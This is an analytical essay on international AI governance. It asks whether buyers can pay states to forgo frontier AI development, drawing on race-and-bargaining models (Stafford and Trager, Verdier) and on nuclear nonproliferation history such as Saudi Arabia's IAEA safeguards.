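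Others think a group of countries could build frontier AI together. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI website, says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. It argues that these countries could support frontier development if they pooled their computing power, though none could match OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project alone. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, imagines a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia, which Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later. If all went well, the coalition might deploy a frontier model within two years of starting, but Leicht doesn't expect any of this to happen.

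The disagreement is largely about what a developer needs to pay for. The OECD article puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps rising to several billion, and cites DeepSeek and Mistral as developers that came close to the leaders while spending less. Leicht considers the widely quoted training costs of Chinese models misleading because they leave out research experiments, much of the later training, and the AI agents that now do a lot of a laboratory's work. Leicht estimates $500bn over four years, including about 3 million advanced chips, and admits that the hardware figures could be off by a lot. But even a tenth of the total would be more than the EU hopes to raise for its gigafactories.

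The closest thing to a case for one country succeeding alone is Scher and colleagues' expectation that, if the leaders stopped, the next closest actor would catch up in a couple of years. But South Korea might be able to reach the point where OpenAI stopped and still never catch OpenAI in a race.

A coalition would also change which states are worth paying. Leicht expects the United States to try to buy off individual members, for example by offering Britain data-centre investment and a broad exemption from export controls. Suppose a coalition has a 4% chance of reaching the frontier, would add 5 points of risk if it did, and would collapse without one particular member. Before allowing for replacement, that member's withdrawal would reduce expected risk by 0.2 points, even if the member had almost no chance of building frontier AI alone. Its promise of restraint would have to cover joint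 projects, because otherwise it could keep the promise at home while helping to fund a frontier model abroad.

### The case for buying early

A state may be worth paying before it becomes a plausible entrant, because its odds of entering may rise while its promise remains in force. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall about 80-fold over four years.

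Their draft agreement would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Very few countries can compete at the frontier, but dozens could afford the chips for a run of that size. A thousand Nvidia H100s would cost about $31m at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. An H100 can reach 10^15 operations a second with low-precision arithmetic, and a thousand chips that sustained that speed could finish the run in about 12 days. After four more years of progress at the same rate, the same run would produce a model that takes about 8 × 10^25 operations to train today.

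If the 0.1% state's odds rose to 10% as a result, the price of its restraint would rise from $1bn to $100bn. A buyer who had secured a lasting promise at the start would have paid $1bn for restraint that would now cost $100bn.

But cheaper methods help a follower catch up only if the frontier does not advance faster than costs fall. While the leaders race, the cost of a frontier model keeps rising, and the OECD article warns that barriers such as the concentration of computing power and talent will probably grow. Many followers' odds of catching up would then fall, and the buyer would have paid for restraint that would soon be worthless. Buying early is therefore largely a bet that the leaders will stop later. Even if they do, followers' odds may rise slowly, because the draft agreement would also restrict the research that makes training cheaper.

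The early price may not be so low either. A government that sees a one in five chance of its odds reaching 10% will ask for about $20bn. It will accept $1bn only if it hasn't noticed the trend, or if the ministers who sign care little about what happens after they leave office. Ministers may well be that short-sighted, but their successors may not want to keep a promise that has become so expensive.

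Withdrawal clauses make it easier for states to abandon a commitment to restraint. Many treaties let members leave, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a departing state to explain what extraordinary events led to its decision. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, which is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so this notice is meant to let signatories restart in time to stay ahead of an outsider that has just acquired the necessary chips. But a member whose own prospects had improved could use the same clause.

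Even without the clause, a state could sometimes leave under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks this might apply if an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories. The argument would be weak for a state whose odds had risen because of a trend that everyone knew about when they signed. Even so, a weak legal case may not stop a determined government from leaving. The United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT as legitimate, but North Korea has nuclear weapons.

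A buyer can limit the loss by paying in annual instalments and stopping if the state leaves. But a state whose odds have risen can demand a larger instalment each year, so the buyer loses the low early price that made the deal attractive.

The state offering an inducement may also fail to deliver it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models, less than two weeks after the company announced it was extending Mythos access to fifteen partner countries. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, cite the episode as a reminder of how much other countries depend on Washington for frontier AI. The government later lifted the restrictions. A country that had given up frontier development in return for access to those models would have lost that access for a time and gained a new reason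 to want a model of its own.

### How Saudi Arabia outgrew its inspections

Saudi Arabia's nuclear agreements show what can happen when a state outgrows terms meant for countries with very little to inspect. The kingdom joined the NPT in 1988, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. On 16 June 2005 it signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and a small quantities protocol, which lightens inspections. VOA's *Saudi Arabia, IAEA Reach Agreement Limiting Nuclear Inspections* reported that Western governments had lobbied against the protocol, but that the IAEA said the kingdom qualified because it had no significant stockpiles of nuclear material and no plans to develop weapons.

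Saudi Arabia signed its protocol in the same month that the IAEA's board endorsed the view that such protocols were a weakness in the inspection system. The board tightened the standard text three months later, on 20 September, but the version that entered into force for Saudi Arabia on 13 January 2009 was the old one.

The protocol had a built-in limit. The IAEA's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009) suspended most of the detailed procedures only until the kingdom had more than a set quantity of nuclear material, or had any in a facility. Saudi Arabia had to give six months' notice before putting material into a facility. The underlying safeguards agreement lasts as long as the kingdom belongs to the NPT.

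Saudi Arabia's nuclear plans expanded considerably without reaching that limit. A 2017 plan called for two large power reactors. An Argentine company also built a research reactor, which is complete but did not end the suspension because it has no fuel. The Arms Control Association (2026) says Riyadh was slow to update the protocol despite repeated requests from the IAEA.

In September 2023 the Saudi government announced that it would give up the protocol. The Washington Institute's *Saudi Arabia Signals It Will Accept Stricter Nuclear Inspections* interpreted this as a concession in talks on normalising relations with Israel. The kingdom formally requested the change in July 2024, and the protocol ended on 31 December, according to a 2024 IAEA notice. The Arms Control Association says the kingdom negotiated its comprehensive safeguards agreement in 2024, but IAEA documents show that the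 agreement had been in force since 2009 and only the protocol ended in 2024.

In more than a decade of talks on nuclear cooperation, the United States pressed Saudi Arabia to accept an additional protocol, which allows wider inspections, and to give up uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel. The UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 deal with the United States (Al-Monitor, 2026). The agreement that Washington and Riyadh signed in July 2026 requires none of these commitments. It opens a path to Saudi enrichment, subject to a two-year joint study of its commercial viability, and its extra inspections apply only to sites the deal covers. The AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) forecast that the agreement would enter into force in December 2026. Two senators who oppose it said on 1 December that they expected a vote on blocking it within days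 (Zengerle, 2026, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*).

By then Saudi Arabia had more bargaining power. It had sought bids for its reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, and the Trump administration wanted the business for American companies. Saudi restraint also depended on Iran's. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible. The United States could not remove that condition by offering inducements to Saudi Arabia alone.

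The Saudi case offers mixed evidence on the value of securing restraint early. The Arms Control Association finds no evidence that Saudi Arabia has violated its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Because its safeguards agreement was already in force, ending the small quantities protocol was enough to bring in the full standard procedures. But the early agreement did not secure the stricter terms that the United States wanted once the Saudi programme became more ambitious. A growing programme need not lead to weaker terms, though. The UAE also outgrew its small quantities protocol, which it gave up in 2019 according to UNIDIR's *Harmonizing the minimum nuclear non-proliferation commitments of States in the Middle East*, but it had already promised in 2009 to forgo enrichment.

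An AI agreement with similarly light terms for minor states would need to trigger full inspections earlier. Saudi Arabia's protocol was in force for almost 16 years, whereas a developer has completed a frontier data centre in about four months. A state that had to give notice only when it was about to start training could already have everything it needed. Requiring notice when it ordered the chips would give inspectors more time and let them check the state's declaration against the seller's records.

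## How far behind a state can be and still get a deal that lasts

A state that gives up frontier AI in return for regular payments needs a way to keep the payments coming. Its main leverage is the threat to start building again, and that threat is weak if the state was never likely to get far. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a technology race between two states to find how far behind one can be and still get a lasting deal. They call the paper a preliminary draft, and one of its two main results rests partly on numerical computation, so the reasoning is more useful than the exact thresholds.

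### The race and the deal

The race is between two states, a leader and a laggard. Knowledge of AI comes in whole units, each building on the last, and the gap is the number of units by which the laggard trails. In each period, each state chooses whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research has a fixed chance of producing another unit of knowledge and a fixed chance of causing an accident that hurts both states.

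The first state to reach a certain level of knowledge discovers "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation between the two states. Neither knows that level in advance, and each new discovery at the frontier has the same chance of being the decisive one. After the breakthrough, the winner receives a prize and the loser suffers a loss in every period, and neither has any further moves.

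Knowledge is valuable before that point too. If only the leader has a unit of knowledge, it gets the unit's whole value each period, and if both states have it, they get half each. After each round of research, the leader can give the laggard some of the knowledge it lacks. The leader then loses half the value of each unit it shares in every later period. The laggard can use this knowledge without risking an accident, because the leader has already tested it.

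Under the deal that Stafford and Trager examine, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something, it shares one unit of older knowledge, which keeps the gap constant. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard starts researching, the deal ends for good and both states act as they would have without one. While the deal lasts, the leader is certain to win, and the laggard gains knowledge without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer accidents, since only one of them is experimenting. The deal doesn't stop the leader from reaching transformative AI, and the model leaves out any danger from the breakthrough itself.

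### Laggards with no hope of winning

If ordinary AI knowledge is worth little, a state that falls far enough behind will drop out without any inducement. Its research brings in less than it spends, and its chance of winning the prize is too small to make up the difference. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. They use the same name when a distant laggard would keep researching but the leader shares knowledge with it in exchange for stopping. By then the leader has almost no fear of losing, but it may still want to avoid the laggard's accidents. If those accidents would be harmful enough, the leader will keep sharing knowledge however wide the gap.

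If ordinary knowledge is valuable enough, even a state that is hopelessly far behind keeps researching. In the paper's main numerical example, a unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 per period, research succeeds 40% of the time, and a benefit next period counts for 95% of the same benefit now. A state that far behind gets half the value of any unit it discovers, or 0.45 per period. A benefit of 1 in every later period is worth 19 now, so one period's research is worth 0.4 × 0.45 × 19, or about 3.4. That research costs 1, plus 0.25 in expected accident losses. The state would stop researching only if the value of a unit fell below about 0.33 per period.

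For a state this far behind, "racing" means little more than doing ordinary AI research because it is profitable. A minor state that refrained from frontier AI would give up much less than it would under the complete halt in the model, since it could keep adapting AI systems for its hospitals and banks. Stafford and Trager accept that a real agreement might allow some related research. With that allowance, most minor states are probably closest to the laggard that drops out without an inducement.

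Laggards may sometimes take more risks rather than give up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants in a simple race chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. Those who were behind tended to take the risky option more often than those who were ahead. This evidence is weak because it comes from an exploratory analysis of 338 people after both preregistered hypotheses had failed, and the effect was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for first-round choices. Participants also could not drop out of the race. But a government that had staked its reputation on a national model might well react the same way.

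### Neither too close nor too far

If a state far behind would keep researching and the leader wouldn't offer it an inducement to stop, the two might still reach a deal when the gap is smaller. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. In their example, each frontier discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative, the winner gains 1 per period, and the loser loses 4.

| Gap | Laggard | Leader | Result |
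|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses | Accepts | Race |
| 2 | Accepts | Accepts | Deal |
| 3 or more | Accepts | Refuses | Race |

In this example, a deal is possible only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give it up. At a gap of three, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. With other numbers, more than one gap can allow a deal.

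The leader will agree to a deal only if it has something to fear from losing. If the loser's loss falls from 4 to 1, the laggard will accept a deal at any gap, but the leader will refuse at every gap because it no longer thinks the laggard's restraint is worth a deal. According to Stafford and Trager, high stakes, frequent discoveries and a low chance that any one discovery is transformative all help to create a middle range of gaps at which both sides will accept. Ordinary knowledge must also be moderately valuable, because if it is worth too much, no gap will satisfy both sides.

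A negotiator can't tell from this which real countries fall in the middle range. Stafford and Trager don't try to measure a unit of knowledge, so we can't know whether the seven-month gap between American and Chinese models equals one unit, two or five.

A similar pattern appears in nuclear bargaining, for partly different reasons. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argues that states extract concessions from Washington most effectively when they have a moderate amount of nuclear latency, the ability to build a weapon fairly quickly without having built one. States with too little can't make a credible threat. Those with too much struggle to convince anybody that they will stop, whereas Stafford and Trager's close laggard prefers to race. Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, argues that the best time to bargain is when a state first becomes able to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium.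 Only a few dozen states have ever built facilities to do either, so most of the world never had this kind of leverage. However, Volpe studied states that had chosen to bargain, so the cases are weaker evidence of how often latency earns concessions at all.

### Why cash can fail where knowledge works

A lump sum is risky for the leader, because the laggard can take the money and resume the race. Spreading out the payments solves that problem, but while the laggard holds back, the leader keeps making discoveries and the gap widens. Eventually the laggard may be so far behind that it wouldn't race even if the payments stopped, and then the leader has no reason to continue them.

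Suppose the laggard knows the leader will stop paying once the gap reaches ten discoveries. At a gap of nine, the leader's next discovery will end the payments, so the laggard does better to resume racing while it still has some chance. The leader therefore has no reason to pay at nine, which gives the laggard a reason to resume at eight. The same reasoning applies at every smaller gap, so the two sides never agree to a deal.

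If the leader shares its knowledge, the gap stays constant and the laggard remains as able to resume the race as it was on the day it signed. That threat gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its promise. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia, and it had no such threat left when Russia broke them.

Cash can still work when discoveries are rare, because a laggard one step from the cutoff can expect many more payments and may prefer to wait. Stafford and Trager find that in some cases both cash and knowledge work, and in others only cash does. Knowledge works where cash fails when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off. Discoveries in AI come quickly now, but it is much less clear that transformative AI is far away.

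Spaniel similarly argues that deals to buy out a nuclear weapons programme last because the state would start building if the concessions stopped. Spaniel (2019), in *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War*, adds a case in which the state's option to build will expire. If a rival can't credibly threaten a preventive attack today but will be able to later, the state has to build now or lose its chance of concessions. Spaniel uses this to explain why the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons while the United States was still exhausted by the Second World War. A plausible entrant to frontier AI might likewise rush to build if it expected to lose its bargaining power.

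These results complicate the choice of inducement. API access teaches a state little about building its own systems, so it may leave the state no better able than cash would to make the provider keep its word. Chips and technical knowledge give the state a stronger threat against the provider, but they also make its own promise less secure, because it may demand more if they narrow the gap. Fearon describes the general problem in a model of bargaining over territory, where states cannot commit not to demand more once they grow stronger. Stafford and Trager also assume in their model that the shared knowledge is harmless, which it might not be in practice.

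The laggard also has to think about what the leader will do after winning. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that expects to gain a decisive advantage from AI and tries to signal beforehand that it won't use that advantage against a rival's sovereignty. By the time the rival finds out whether the leader meant it, the rival may be unable to enforce any deal.

### What a minor state can hold a payer to

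Sharing knowledge can only preserve a threat that already exists. A minor state starts far behind, so a deal that keeps the gap constant leaves it no more threatening than before.

Suppose a buyer agrees to pay the state with 0.1% odds from the earlier examples its $1bn price in ten annual instalments. After two years the frontier has moved on and the state's odds have fallen to 0.01%. If the buyer stops paying and the state then tries to build frontier AI, the risk rises by 0.0005 of a percentage point. At $200bn per point, the buyer loses $100m worth of safety and saves the $800m it still owed. A state with 20% odds could be in a much better position if its companies had kept working just below the frontier. If its odds had fallen only to 19%, the buyer would lose $190bn worth of safety by stopping and save $160bn in remaining instalments.

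The minor state could ask for the whole $1bn on signing. The buyer needn't worry much that the state will take the money and race anyway, because it has little chance of catching up. But for the same reason, the buyer gains little by paying.

The model's exception is a minor state that could cause serious accidents with ordinary AI. Preventing those accidents might be worth a continuing payment, but helping the state use AI more safely might well be cheaper than paying it to stop.

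The state that is behind could also pay the leader. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a leader too confident of winning to want an equal treaty, and suggests that the laggard could offer it concessions to join. By the paper's calculations, a leader with an 80% chance of winning might still join without concessions. For a minor state that mainly fears other countries' AI, paying a leader to slow down would make more sense than asking the leader for money, if it could afford to.

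Minor states can sometimes benefit from other states' bargaining power. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the NPT should prohibit the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. According to Stafford and Trager, the two superpowers added guarantees of civilian nuclear technology after other governments objected. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of those governments could build a bomb within a decade. The guarantees covered every member, so states with no prospect of a bomb received a promise they could hardly have won alone. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was a bargain of this kind, and argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping the states that joined.

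The choice between cash and knowledge changes if the leader is also holding back. In the model, the leader hands over old knowledge only when it discovers something new. If it stopped advancing, it would have to either share nothing or let each transfer shrink the gap until it had nothing left to give. Cash would become more reliable, because the gap would no longer widen while the laggard held back. A follower's restraint removes the most risk once the leaders have stopped, so cash instalments may be a better way to pay a plausible entrant than the original model suggests, though they still wouldn't give a minor state much of a threat.

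### Cheating, leaks and third states

In the basic model, each side can see what the other is doing, but Stafford and Trager also examine two versions in which one side can cheat unseen. In the first, the laggard can do research in secret, but it cannot fully use its discoveries without revealing them, and an accident would expose the research. Deals still last when transformative AI is many periods away, or when accidents are likely or damaging enough that secret research is not worth the risk.

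In the second version, the leader can hide its discoveries, so it promises to hand over one unit of knowledge on a fixed schedule. This can work too, but the deal may end if bad luck keeps the leader from discovering anything for long enough. The gap then closes and the leader has nothing to share, which the laggard can't distinguish from cheating. Neither version allows for both sides cheating at once, though they probably could in practice.

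A deal can also fail because cheating is detected too late. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that hold each other back without payment, because each knows that the other will race if it cheats. At moderate risk, this works only if hidden progress is discovered quickly enough, since a longer delay lets the cheat build a bigger lead before its rival responds. When the risk is high enough, the firms can sustain restraint whatever the delay, and when it is too low, they cannot sustain it at all. A firm that starts behind races until it catches up, and the leader slows down for it only if it wouldn't lose too much by waiting, so no leader would wait for a minor state.

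In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader also controls what the laggard learns. *Agreements Have a Clock* instead assumes that some of the leader's knowledge spreads to a follower six months behind without any deal. If that happens in practice, the leader has less to offer, and the laggard can do better by refusing.

Stafford and Trager leave races with more than two players to later work, although they think the same basic problems arise. A second laggard would weaken the leader's reason to offer the first a deal, because removing one rival would no longer guarantee victory. The first laggard could also pass what it had learned to the second. Restraint may still be possible with more players, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show that identical firms will all stop by a certain point if each sees immediately when another stops, and they say the argument extends beyond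 two firms. If firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, even two may race forever.

A pause by the leader can tempt a follower to try to overtake it. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) identify conditions under which a frontrunner that fears catastrophe pauses while a less worried laggard keeps racing. A third state in the laggard's position would have more bargaining power once the leaders stopped.

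A second leader would help minor states more directly. Minnich (2025), in *Trump, U.S.-China competition, and the future of technology transfer*, argues that competition between the United States and China will probably give developing countries more chances to obtain technology, since each power has reason to trade it for political support. A minor state could then keep its benefits coming by threatening to change sides, even with no prospect of building frontier AI. But the power providing those benefits would be rewarding loyalty rather than restraint. Minnich also warns that a lasting deal between the two powers, though hard to reach, could make them less willing to trade technology for support. The agreement that would make a plausible entrant's restraint most valuable could therefore weaken minor states' bargaining position.

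## One offer to every state or a separate bargain with each

A buyer who wants restraint from more than a hundred countries, unlike a leader bargaining with one laggard, can choose between two approaches. It can make a *uniform offer*, which gives every state that joins the same inducement on the same terms, or negotiate *tailored bargains*, each fitted to what one state would require to join. A uniform offer takes less diplomacy and looks fairer. But it attracts the states with the least to give up, and raising it far enough to attract any others means giving those first states more than they needed to join.

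### What a single price buys

Suppose the earlier example's three kinds of state consist of 100 states with frontier odds of 0.1%, ten with odds of 2% and two with odds of 20%. Their prices are still $1bn, $20bn and $200bn each. This calculation excludes the fixed cost of each deal and adds up the risks, which is accurate enough when they are this small. If all 112 states held back, the chance of catastrophe would fall by 3.5 percentage points. The 100 minor states account for 0.5 of a point, the ten 2% states for 1 point and the two 20% states for 2 points.

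| Uniform offer to each state | States that accept | Risk removed (points) | Total cost | Cost of the same states through tailored bargains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | 100 | 0.5 | $100bn | $100bn |
| $20bn | 110 | 1.5 | $2,200bn | $300bn |
| $200bn | 112 | 3.5 | $22,400bn | $700bn |

Offering each state $1bn wins over 89% of the states and eliminates 14% of the removable risk. This costs $100bn for half a point of risk, or $200bn per point, the same as tailored bargains would cost. Raising the offer to $20bn brings in ten more states and removes one more point, but it also gives an extra $19bn to each of the hundred states that would have joined anyway. The additional point therefore costs $2,100bn, compared with $200bn through tailored bargains.

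A buyer that must make every state the same offer will probably stop at $1bn, even if it would pay several times the going rate for another point. The plausible entrants then stay out of the deal, because the buyer can't meet their price without paying it to every state.

Economists who study climate treaties have found something similar. In their standard models, each country joins only if it gains by joining, and usually only two or three do so without extra incentives. According to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), Pavlova and de Zeeuw showed in 2013 that large coalitions can hold together when countries differ, but only if they include countries that gain a lot from their own emissions and suffer little from the damage. Those countries contribute little to the common good. So here too, an agreement can have many members and little effect,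 though the parallel is loose because the result concerns which coalitions are stable, not how a buyer should spend its money.

### Three groups of states

Verdier models the nuclear regime to show when a buyer should use each kind of offer. He starts with two neighbours in a local arms race, where *z* is the intensity of their rivalry and *c* is the cost of building nuclear weapons. A state that arms alone gains *z* − *c*, and its unarmed neighbour loses *z*. If both arm, each loses *c*, and if neither does, each gets zero. Arming is therefore worth *z* − *c* to a state whatever its neighbour does.

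The nuclear powers act as a single buyer. They offer a transfer, *a*, to a state that joins the treaty and disarms, and they threaten a sanction, *d*, against a state that refuses. The smallest transfer that persuades a state to join is:

- *a* = *z* − *c* − *d*

With a rivalry of 10, a building cost of 4 and a sanction of 2, the state's price is 4.

The buyer also has to stop members from cheating, so it threatens a separate sanction, *s*, against any member it catches. If *q* is the chance that a cheat escapes detection, the smallest sanction that deters cheating is:

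- *s* = (*z* − *c*) × *q*/(1 − *q*) + *d*

In the same example, the sanction has to be 8 if half of all cheats escape, but only 3.5 if a fifth do. The formula also implies that a harsher penalty for staying out requires a harsher penalty for cheating. A state that joined mainly to avoid punishment receives a smaller transfer, so it has less to lose if inspectors catch it. Verdier adds that harsher penalties for staying out bring in states with higher compliance costs, and these states are harder to deter from cheating. An AI agreement that relied on threats to recruit members would need better inspections, or stronger penalties for cheating, than one that relied on payment.

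Verdier assumes that every deal takes the same resources to negotiate, whether it is a treaty with many members or an agreement with one state. A treaty is negotiated only once but has to give all its members the same inducement. Negotiating with each state separately uses those resources every time, but each deal need only offer what that state requires to agree.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the states divide. It uses single states where the model has pairs of rivals, and it leaves out sanctions for now. Ten states have prices of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Each negotiation costs 2.5, and the buyer values each state's restraint at 9.

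- **Prices of 1 to 3: the treaty alone.** To include the state with a price of 3, the treaty has to pay it 3 and also raise the payment to the two cheaper states from 2 to 3, which makes 5 in all. A separate deal would cost 3 plus 2.5, or 5.5, so the treaty is cheaper.
- **Prices of 4 to 6: bilateral deals.** Bringing in the state with a price of 4 through the treaty would cost 7, because three other states would each get a raise. A separate deal costs 6.5. The most expensive deal in this group costs 8.5, which is still less than the 9 it is worth.
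- **Prices of 7 to 10: exclusion.** A deal with the state at 7 would cost 9.5, so the buyer leaves it out, along with the three states above it.

If the buyer imposes a sanction worth 1 on every state that stays out, all the prices fall by 1, and it becomes worthwhile to include the state that used to ask for 7, at a total of 8.5. The buyer still has to sanction the remaining outsiders, even though this won't change their minds, because otherwise the threat would stop lowering the other states' prices. Sanctions and threats also hurt the buyer, which limits how much it can use them.

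Verdier finds all three groups in the history of the NPT. Sweden, whose prime minister told the United States in 1963 that the country could develop nuclear weapons fairly quickly, joined on the treaty's own terms. The NATO allies also had an American security guarantee. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. But the punishment of outsiders was much less consistent than the model implies. The Carter administration exempted India from sanctions, and the United States kept up full military aid to Pakistan until 1990, because the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had given Washington other uses for its influence in the region. A state important enough to sanction may also be important for other reasons.

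### Paying states that would have joined for less

The treaty in the ten-state example gives each member 3, although one would have accepted 1 and another 2. Verdier calls the difference the agent surplus, by analogy with the profit that low-cost producers make when everyone sells at the same market price. Mexico, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Senegal and Morocco ratified the NPT quickly, and Verdier thinks such countries would probably have forgone nuclear weapons for much less than it offered.

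In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, Thompson and Verdier apply the same idea to investment, human rights, climate and trade agreements. They expect a multilateral treaty alone when negotiation costs are high and the surplus is small, and bilateral deals when negotiation costs are low and the surplus is large. When both the costs and the surplus are large, the best arrangement combines a treaty with bilateral deals, and it leaves out more countries than either one alone.

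The AI example strongly favours a mixture. A uniform offer of $20bn pays a surplus of $1,900bn to the hundred minor states. The buyer could avoid this by offering $1bn to everyone and negotiating a further $19bn with each of the ten 2% states. The uniform offer would be cheaper only if those ten negotiations cost more than $190bn each. The minor states all have the same price, so one treaty could cover them without separate talks.

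Thompson and Verdier also expect the rules that apply equally to every member of a regime to demand little, since demanding more would mean compensating every member as much as the most reluctant one. For AI, that might mean a general treaty that requires a simple promise and some reporting, and separate agreements on continuous inspection with the few states that have data centres to inspect.

### The test on nuclear ratifications

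Verdier tested the argument using the dates when countries ratified the NPT. The main analysis covers 157 countries, 151 of which ratified during the period studied. A Cox proportional hazards model estimates how the characteristics of countries that have not yet ratified raise or lower the rate at which they do.

| Characteristic | Change in the rate of ratification |
|---|---|
| Long-running rivalry with another country | −41% |
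| Defence guarantee from the United States or the Soviet Union/Russia | +71% |
| Membership of the Rio Pact, the inter-American defence treaty | −57% |
| US aid per head, one standard deviation above the mean | +4% |
| GDP per head, one standard deviation above the mean | −35% |
| Population, one standard deviation above the mean | −23% |

Most of this fits the model. Rivalry makes a weapon more valuable, and wealth and size make it easier to afford, so all three should raise what a state demands in return for restraint and make it slower to agree. A guarantee should do the opposite because it meets part of that demand.

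The model fits the data less well than it first appears. Since only six of the 157 countries failed to ratify, the data mostly show how long states took to join, and a country that joined twenty years late was not excluded in the model's sense. Rivalry and guarantees had no statistically significant effect until Verdier controlled for the Rio Pact, whose members were slow to ratify for reasons the model doesn't explain. The evidence on US aid is weaker still, because the estimated effect was negative in three of the four versions and became positive only when Verdier dropped a measure of democracy that overlapped with aid.

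The guarantees are also hard to interpret as inducements. The data record which countries had a superpower ally in a given year, and many of these alliances, including NATO, were older than the treaty. A country that already felt safe under American protection might have ratified early because it had little need for its own bomb. That would still support the idea that secure states need less inducement to accept restraint, but it wouldn't show that the country ratified in exchange for the guarantee.

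Another test concerns the penalty for staying out of the treaty. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control what they sold. They soon disagreed over who could sell what, and the group did not meet for thirteen years. Between 1977 and 1991, countries ratified the treaty at about half the rate of the years before and after. Verdier attributes the drop to the suppliers' disunity, which made it easier to get nuclear technology without joining. Comparing periods can't rule out other causes, such as the end of the Cold War, but the result is relevant to AI because several proposals depend on a similarly small group of suppliers staying united.

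Joining the treaty is also a poor measure of restraint. According to Verdier, Libya, Iran, Iraq and North Korea all began cheating in those years while they were members.

### When the costliest states are the most dangerous

The nuclear powers in Verdier's model value every state equally. A buyer of AI restraint that did the same, at $25bn per state, would sign up the hundred minor states and the ten 2% states but leave out the two 20% states, which account for 57% of the removable risk.

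Suppose the buyer instead pays for reductions in risk, up to $250bn per percentage point. A minor state's restraint is then worth $1.25bn, a 2% state's $25bn and a 20% state's $250bn. Each is worth somewhat more than its price, so price alone excludes no one. If every separate negotiation costs $2bn, the buyer gains $48bn from a deal with a 20% state and $3bn from one with a 2% state, but loses $1.75bn on one with a minor state. The buyer therefore leaves out the cheapest states instead of the most expensive. Minor states can still join through a shared treaty if their part of the negotiations costs less than $250m each.

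The buyer will again leave out a state that is expensive because it badly wants frontier AI. A 20% state that values the frontier at $3,000bn would ask for $600bn, but its restraint is still worth only $250bn to this buyer. The buyer is right not to pay that price, but the state still carries a full point of risk. The buyer should be willing to spend up to $250bn on other ways of removing that point, compared with $1.25bn for a minor state. Sanctions would have to cost the state at least $350bn to bring its price down to $250bn and make a payment worthwhile. A uniform penalty on every outsider would be far too mild for this state and needlessly harsh for a small country that hadn't got round to joining.

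Leaving a dangerous state out can also raise the price of the others' restraint. The model does not include this effect, because in it arming is worth the same to a state whether or not its neighbour arms, and both members of a pair face the same terms. Yet Verdier expects countries to coordinate with their neighbours on joining, and found some sign in the data that they did. If having two determined entrants outside an AI agreement doubled the price of restraint for the ten 2% states, the buyer would have to pay another $200bn, which it should count as part of the cost of leaving the two out.

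### States that exaggerate

So far we have assumed that the buyer knows every state's price. Verdier makes this assumption deliberately, to keep the model focused on the choice between treaties and bilateral deals. In practice, a government knows more about its own plans than the buyer does, and if the buyer pays more to states that seem likely to reach the frontier, every state will want to give that impression.

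Tailored bargains save money only to the extent that the buyer can tell states apart. If ten of the hundred minor states passed themselves off as 2% states, the tailored bargains would cost $190bn more. If all hundred did, the buyer would pay $20bn to each of 110 states, or $2,200bn in total, the same as under the uniform offer.

A government can exaggerate its prospects in AI by announcing a national model, recruiting a few well-known researchers or signing a letter of intent for a large data centre. It can also overstate how much it wants to win. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* presents a model in which a state stays out of a treaty if it has a good enough chance of winning the race, values victory highly and thinks catastrophe unlikely. A government that wanted concessions could therefore gain by sounding confident, ambitious and unafraid.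 Inspectors who can count its chips still can't measure how much it wants to win or fears catastrophe.

Some states could build real programmes instead of merely exaggerating the ones they have. A minor state stands to gain $19bn by being taken for a 2% state, while a cluster of 100,000 GPUs costs only $3–5bn by the estimate given earlier. It could build the cluster and still come out well ahead, in which case the offer would have created the sort of programme it was meant to prevent. One defence is to base payments on what a state had before the offer was announced, although that would penalise countries whose programmes later grew for reasons unrelated to the offer.

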